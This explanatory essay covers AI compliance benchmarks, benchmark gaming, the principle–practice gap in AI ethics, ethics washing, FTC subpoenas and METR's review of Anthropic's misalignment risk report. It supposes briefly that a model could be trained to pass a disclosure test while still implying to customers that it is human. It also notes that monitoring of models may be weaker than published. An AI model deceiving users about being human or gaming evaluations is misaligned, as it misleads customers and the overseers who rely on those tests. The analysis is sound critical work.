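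The experts often disagreed. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Marino and colleagues call 0.651 moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from one unusually strict expert and one unusually lenient one. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786, but the researchers kept both experts' scores to avoid choosing the data after seeing the results.

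The 0.863 figure compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with a median, which smooths out individual quirks, while the 0.651 figure compares individual lawyers with each other, so the gap doesn't show that the model is a better judge than the lawyers. A fairer test is whether a model's scores are closer than a given expert's to those of the remaining experts. The researchers ran such a test with three experts and 60 excerpts. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed as a substitute for all three, GPT-5 and Grok 4 for two, and the other seven models for none. This is good evidence that the best model could stand in for one of these experts, but it doesn't show that the experts were right.

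The experts disagreed most about risk management in a credit-scoring system. One gave it a 1 and two gave it a 5, so the median was 5. A model that answered 5 would have matched the median exactly, and one that answered 1 would have made the largest possible error. But the expert who gave it a 1 may have noticed a flaw that the others missed, and a model can reach the same score as the majority by making the same mistakes. The median was the best answer the researchers had, but it doesn't establish whether a lender has broken the law, and no court had yet interpreted these parts of the Act when the experts did their work.

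A company that gets the same reassuring answer from GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini has probably learned little more than it would have from one of them. The two models agreed with each other (0.92) much more than either agreed with the experts (0.775 and 0.730), and both gave higher scores than the experts for 42.5% of the excerpts.

### A judged document is not a judged system

One excerpt describes SafeRoute, an invented system that warns city traffic centres about dangerous road conditions. Its data came mostly from wealthy central districts. Poorer and suburban areas had about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system underestimated risks there by 17% on average. The developer tried to correct this, didn't fully succeed and added a warning to the manual. The experts gave the excerpt scores of 2, 3 and 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it a 3, sensibly citing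 the developer's documentation of the problem as a strength and the failure to solve it as a weakness.

But everyone could see the problem only because the developer disclosed it. If the developer had left out the figures and written that the data "covers 25 urban districts", which is true, the score might have gone up, but drivers in the suburbs would still have received poor warnings. AIReg-Bench can't show how often a language model would catch such an omission, because the researchers told GPT-4.1 mini not to invent violations that consisted of lies or missing details. This was reasonable, since experts can't score a fault that isn't in the document, but it means the benchmark measures how well a model judges honest documents.

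AIReg-Bench tests only a single reading, but compliance experts told Marino and colleagues that real assessments often involve long conversations between lawyers, engineers and regulators. A human assessor who read about the 25 districts could ask for a list and notice that the suburbs were missing. A language model with access to the developer's data could perhaps do the same.

### When the measure becomes the target

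Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. It is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A compliance score is an obvious target because a good one could help a company sell its product.

A benchmark becomes less reliable when a model has been trained on its questions. This can happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the internet, where many benchmarks are public. COMPL-AI's second version includes SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI said that this benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

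ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI list contamination (test questions appearing in training data) and saturation (nearly every model getting top marks) among their reasons for replacing benchmarks. So far, eight of the nine capability tests in their new list are new, but all six tests for bias, fairness and interpretability come from the first version. One of these six is BBQ, whose questions about social bias have been public since about 2022. Models from 2024 already scored between 0.88 and 0.98 on it. A score of 0.99 today could mean that a model is less biased or that it was trained on the questions.

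Saturation also makes results look better than they are. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026), which its makers call preliminary, ranks 17 language models on criteria such as respect for human rights and support for democracy. The five highest-ranked models all score 100 on one criterion. Because the overall score is an average, this criterion raises the top model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 71 to 81 without distinguishing it from the other four. The score doesn't give a developer the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, though the word "certificate" and the phrase "in conformity with the EU AI Act" might suggest to a buyer that it has legal force.

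None of this shows that a company has deliberately gamed a compliance benchmark, since models can also reach the top of a scale by improving. But the disclosure test would be easy to game. A developer could train a model to answer "no" to any question containing the word "human". The model would pass, but it might still imply to a customer that it is human, for example by saying "my colleagues and I are in the office until six".

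Companies that use a language model to judge their own documents could also raise their scores by choosing a more lenient model. On the same 120 excerpts, o3 mini's scores were on average 0.74 points above the experts' median and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were 0.23 points below it. Switching from Gemini to o3 mini would therefore raise a company's average by almost a full point on a five-point scale, with no change to its systems or documents. Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could write their documents to please the model. They didn't measure how well that works, and testing this is probably the most important experiment to do before regulators rely on such tools.

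An outside body could keep some of the test questions secret and replace them regularly. It could also choose the model that judges documents and the instructions it follows, and include some documents with known faults to see whether the model finds them. These precautions cost money, and the body would need access to models and documents that companies prefer to keep private.

### Why a small company might still use them

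Marino and colleagues cite estimates that a compliance assessment can take up to two and a half days, cost €7,500 per system and account for as much as 17% of the cost of an AI project. A bank can easily afford that, but a start-up with four employees and three products may not be able to. If small companies can't pay for assessments, some will break the law without knowing it, and others will leave the market to larger competitors.

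The automated tools take much less time than expert review. Marino and colleagues expected their experts to spend about 20 minutes on each excerpt, so 360 reviews would have taken about 120 hours. A language model can read the same excerpts in a small fraction of that time and repeat the review after every change. INSAIT (2024) presented COMPL-AI as a free, open-source framework, and an engineer can start all its tests with a single command.

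Another advantage of language models is consistency. Two of the six legal experts differed so much in strictness that a company's result could depend on which of them assessed it. Using one model with the same instructions for every company removes this difference between assessors. But if that model is too lenient and is used across an industry, it would miss the same kind of violation at every company, whereas a lenient lawyer affects only a few clients.

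Vendors sometimes promise more than this. LatticeFlow AI (2026) launched AI Atlas, a public registry that links governance frameworks to ready-made tests, and said the registry "replaces manual work and static documentation". AI Atlas can't replace the technical documentation that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

These tools are most useful for finding problems early. A start-up could use a language model to identify which parts of Article 10, on data, its draft documentation doesn't address. If the output indicates that the draft never mentions older applicants, an engineer can check this in a few minutes, and it matters little whether the model's judgments generally match those of lawyers. A low benchmark score also gives the company something to investigate. As with the ALTAI checklist, a good result is much weaker evidence, especially if the company chose the test itself.

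Ivanov and Penchev collected their benchmarks for use with Z-Inspection, a method in which people from several disciplines examine a system together by working through realistic scenarios, comparing the developer's claims with the evidence and looking for ethical tensions. For SafeRoute, a language model might detect the gap in the data, a benchmark might measure how far off the predictions are, and someone who lives in the suburbs could say whether a warning in the manual is good enough.

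## Whether principles change what developers do

Researchers call the difference between what published principles say and what developers do the principle–practice gap. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, give five explanations for it, ranging from a divide between disciplines to an overabundance of tools. A year earlier, Brent Mittelstadt had argued that the gap would be hard to close. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, starts from the fact that AI principles closely resemble those of medical ethics, which have influenced how doctors behave. In outline, the argument runs:

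1. Doctors share a basic aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have neither.
2. Medicine has a long professional history that tells doctors what good conduct is. AI development doesn't.
3. Medicine has proven methods for turning principles into everyday practice. AI development doesn't.
4. Doctors who behave badly can lose their licence or face a malpractice claim. AI developers face little of the kind.
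5. So similar principles will probably achieve less in AI than in medicine, and cannot guarantee ethical AI by themselves.

The argument assumes that AI needs the same supports as medicine, which is open to question. Workers in a food factory don't belong to an ancient profession or owe a special duty to the people who eat what they make, yet inspections and the law keep most food safe. If strong law can make up for the lack of a shared profession, the third and fourth premises matter much more than the first two.

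### The four premises in 2026

**Common aims.** As Mittelstadt pointed out, companies and their employees still owe their main duty to shareholders. The EU AI Act's duties for loan models won't change that, because they don't require developers to put applicants first.

A common aim may also help less than the argument implies. Cools (2025, *Navigating the responsible AI landscape*) interviewed 22 experts about transparency and explainability at the BBC, a public-service broadcaster, and found a gap there too. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026, *Beyond the principle-practice gap*) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems against human trafficking. All wanted to stop exploitation, but they disagreed about what that required. One, whose organisation runs a chatbot for people who may be victims, avoided collecting personal data because an abuser might find it. Another, an online investigator,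 wanted to use as much data as possible and thought privacy should give way when people are being exploited.

Medical ethics developed partly in response to scandals. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the US Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI development now has some features of a profession, including specialist jobs in responsible AI, but these jobs don't require a licence. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. The EU chose to regulate products and companies instead.

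Developers could draw on another field's history. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) recommends human rights law, which courts and UN bodies have spent decades interpreting. Four of the paper's five authors worked at Google. It also recommends the UN's guidance for businesses, under which a harm is judged by how many people it affects, how grave it is and whether anyone can put it right. By the last test, a wrongly refused loan that the bank approves a week later is less serious than one that causes a family to lose its home. The guidance gives developers a way to compare harms, but it doesn't give them a professional reputation to protect.

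Doctors mostly follow hospital policies and precedents rather than applying principles directly, and ethics committees assess hard cases. AI developers now have checklists, toolkits and one harmonised European standard. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposed internal audits that check a system against the company's own declared principles before release. Few of these methods have been tested in a way that could prove they work, and even the surgical checklist had mixed results in large studies.

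Accountability has changed the most. In 2019 the main professional associations for computing could do little more than expel a member, who could still work in the field. A company that breaks the AI Act can now face heavy fines, although the rules for most high-risk systems haven't started to apply. But these fines apply to the company, and an engineer who knowingly releases a discriminatory model can still get another job because the work doesn't require a licence that can be taken away, as a doctor's does.

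Mittelstadt's conclusion therefore still holds, but it is a weaker objection to government policy now that few governments rely on principles alone.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

If principles influence developers directly, reading them should change some of their decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this using the code of ethics of the ACM, an association for computing professionals, which says the code is meant to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. Their study, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, included 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

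Participants imagined they had just joined a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was built on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then decided what to do in 11 situations, most of them based on real dilemmas that programmers had posted online. For each, they could choose one of two actions or say they were unsure.

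The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Based on the published counts, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (43%) would have built such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't (38%).

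This is weaker evidence against codes than it may seem. Both groups had heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the ACM code added to that message. The groups were also so small that, if the code had changed the professionals' answers to the Volkswagen question by 15 percentage points, the study would have missed it more often than not. And participants only said what they would do, without pressure from a manager to deliver the software. Such pressure would probably weaken a code's influence further, but a company that enforced its code could strengthen it. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that codes had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

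Knowing about the scandal may have mattered more than the code of ethics. When asked afterwards whether they had recognised any news stories, 19 of the 63 students mentioned the Volkswagen case. None of those 19 would have built the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may make better decisions if they can connect their decisions with well-known cases. However, students who follow such news may already have cared more about ethics, which could explain the difference.

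### Half a decade of research in companies

Much more research is based on asking developers about their actual work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the field well but have some stake in how it looks.

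The review describes real progress. In studies from before about 2022, many developers had never tested a model for fairness, and those who found a bias often did so by chance. Since 2023, more developers have described regular procedures and specialist roles. Companies have also adopted the toolkits that researchers once had to introduce to them. Some now count good documentation towards employees' performance targets, and participants in Madaio's checklist study had asked for fairness work to count in the same way.

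More than 120 of the 161 papers nevertheless reported that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI work. A similar number found that even the people assigned to responsible AI often lacked the necessary expertise. In one study, practitioners ran all the fairness metrics in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. More than 100 papers described the available guidance and tools as too abstract for real projects. Start-ups had the most trouble finding time and money.

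Most of this evidence comes from what people told researchers. Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments. Only nine had participants from Asia. Many of the comparisons over time are between different people at different companies, so later studies may have recruited people who were more interested in the subject. One study avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people around them had come to take AI ethics more seriously. That is good evidence of a change in attitudes, but it doesn't show that any product became fairer.

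It is also hard to tell how much of the progress came from principles. Practitioners often used the risk of regulation to persuade their managers to pay for responsible AI, sometimes before the rules had taken effect. In four surveys that asked practitioners to rank the principles, privacy always came first, while the rankings of fairness and transparency varied. In open-source projects, too, most calls to responsible-AI libraries were for privacy. Privacy has been subject to strict EU law since 2018, but law is probably not the whole explanation, because engineers may also be more familiar with privacy. Still, almost every list of principles includes both privacy and fairness, and privacy, which has more law behind it, gets more consistent attention.

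Deng and colleagues found little research on generative AI, so their review has the least evidence on the companies whose models now reach the most people. They call for studies of leading developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### What OpenAI's vocabulary can show

Researchers without access to a company can still study what it publishes. For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website, dated December 2015 to July 2025, and counted words related to ethics and safety. Only 16 articles (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word such as "ethical". The table shows how often four groups of words appeared in selected years.

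| Word group | 2018 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Safe, safety | 30 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 11 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Alignment | 2 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 |

The article that mentioned ethics most often announced the appointment of a compliance officer whose previous job title included the word. OpenAI's research publications used the vocabulary more often, in 31 of 180 (17%). Two of the three publications that used it most had co-authors from outside the company.

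Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI increasingly leaves out the vocabulary of ethics, and that their results show significant ethics washing. The counts don't support the first claim, because OpenAI's website hardly used the word "ethics" to begin with. The word didn't appear at all from 2015 to 2018, and it appeared most often in 2024. Talk of safety and risk grew, but the table gives raw totals, which also rise when a company publishes more.

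Word counts can mislead in other ways. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly as a technical term for the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions. OpenAI's vocabulary may also reflect which research community it belongs to. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes tensions between the fields of AI safety and AI ethics, which influence the risks that companies and governments prioritise. A company that talks only about safety may therefore be neglecting discrimination, but someone would have to examine its tests and decisions to find out.

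### Telling ethics washing from honest failure

Ethics washing means making ethical commitments to improve a reputation or delay regulation, without letting them constrain what the organisation does. A broken commitment alone doesn't show ethics washing, because organisations also fail at things they seriously try to do.

Suppose the invented bank advertises that its loan model's approval rates for different ethnic groups differ by no more than 10 percentage points, when the real gap is 20. In one version, an analyst had to guess applicants' ethnicity from their surnames, and the errors made the gap look like 8 points. In another, a manager saw the correct figure and approved the advertisement anyway. The refused applicants are equally badly off in both versions, but only the second is ethics washing. Several kinds of evidence could help distinguish the two cases.

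| Evidence | Points to ethics washing | Points to honest failure |
|---|---|---|
| What managers knew | They had seen results that contradicted the claim | The results they had seen supported it |
| Staff and authority | Nobody had the time or power to act on the principle | A team did, but it lacked data or skill |
| Cost to the organisation | The principle never changed a decision | It delayed or stopped at least one product |
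| Response to a failure | The organisation hid it or quietly reworded the promise | It told those affected and fixed the problem |
| Attitude to regulation | It praised the principle and opposed any binding version | It accepted binding rules or proposed workable ones |

Only the first row is conclusive on its own. The others can have innocent explanations. For example, a company may have good reasons to oppose a badly drafted law. The best evidence is what managers knew, but that is usually recorded in internal emails and test reports that outsiders can't see.

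Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which an organisation sets up committees and paperwork that satisfy a regulator but leave its products much as they were. They cite legal research on US companies, which built up personnel departments in response to anti-discrimination law. Courts came to treat such procedures as evidence of care, even where practices hadn't changed. It is more useful to ask which decisions would have been different without a procedure than to look for dishonesty, because the people who run it may be entirely sincere.

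### The case against the idea of a gap

Some researchers think it is misleading to describe a gap between principles and practice. In *The Gaps that Never Were*, Ruster and Davis (2025) argue that the idea of a gap to be bridged rests on three assumptions: that principles and practices are separate, that organisations move from one to the other in a straight line, and that neither changes in the meantime. They did fieldwork with three start-ups that were revising their principles and practices, and found that the two influenced each other and that the organisations' values changed with time and circumstances.

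In the anti-trafficking study, for example, a team building a tool to screen workers for signs of exploitation considered taking photographs to distinguish people with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the developers decided that photographs could put workers in too much danger. A principle such as "protect privacy" would not have settled the question in advance, because misidentifying a worker could also do harm. The team worked out what privacy required by making the decision, and can apply what it learned to the next one.

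Do-Ngoc and Carmel also argue that there is no single gap, because an ethical concern can get lost at four different points:

- **Nobody recognises it.** Asked whether demographic data could lead to racial profiling, an investigator had little to say.
- **Something else outweighs it.** A developer of software that rates suppliers' risks said that the business needed to "drive revenue first".
- **People can't act on it.** A researcher wanted to work alongside the future users of a tool, but the fellowship that paid for the project gave no money or authority for that.
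- **It doesn't last in the product.** Some tools fell out of use after the staff responsible for them left.

Ethics training might help with the first problem but would not help the researcher without money. On this view, an organisation should first find out where its concerns get dropped, instead of buying another toolkit. It should involve affected people in defining the problem as well as testing the product. It should record the trade-offs it made, including data it chose not to collect, and make someone responsible for the system after the original team leaves. It should also revise its principles when a new case shows they are unclear or wrong.

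The evidence for this view is limited. It comes from three start-ups and 14 interviews, and Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on participants' own accounts and didn't interview any trafficking survivors. Letting practice reshape principles is also risky, because a company could rewrite each principle to fit what it had already done. For example, if the bank missed its ten-point limit, it could redefine fairness as a 20-point limit.

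The University of Helsinki's *The Narrowing of Values* accepts that any principle becomes narrower when people put it into practice. As a partial safeguard, it proposes asking how easily the narrowing can be reversed and how readily people revise it when outsiders complain. The bank could keep dated versions of its principles, publish its reasons for each change, and let applicants' representatives object before a weaker version takes effect.

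The word "gap" overstates the difference between the two sides. Mittelstadt also wanted principles to develop through case studies of real systems, and called ethics "a process, not a destination". Medicine's principles changed in this way, but doctors who broke the rules still faced a licensing board. A start-up that revises its values is usually accountable to no one outside the company.

### Deception law and outside review

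A voluntary principle can become legally enforceable when a company uses it to attract customers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Broadly, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. A company that chooses to tell customers its model has passed a particular safety test may therefore be breaking the law if it never ran the test.

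In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

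A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding that a company did anything wrong. Investigators can use one to get the internal records needed to tell ethics washing from honest failure. If a company published a claim about its safeguards in March, for example, they can ask for its test results from February.

Deception law works best on specific claims, such as "We test every model for leaks of personal data before release." A vague claim like "we care deeply about privacy" is almost impossible to disprove, so companies may respond to enforcement by making their promises vaguer, which would leave customers with less information. Deception law also does little about companies that promise nothing or openly admit their products are risky. The FTC can address some of those cases through its power over unfair practices, but it has to show substantial harm to consumers.

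Some claims are too technical for a consumer agency to judge easily. In October 2026, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, which had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Capabilities are growing quickly, so a low risk in July 2026 gives little reassurance about the next model. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring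 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Someone who read only the public report could not have learned this. The review also accepted the company's conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it, which a pass or fail mark can't convey. METR can judge whether a safety test was any good, but it has no legal power to demand documents or delay a release, so it depends on what a company agrees to show it. The FTC can compel a company to hand over its records but may struggle to judge the quality of a safety test.
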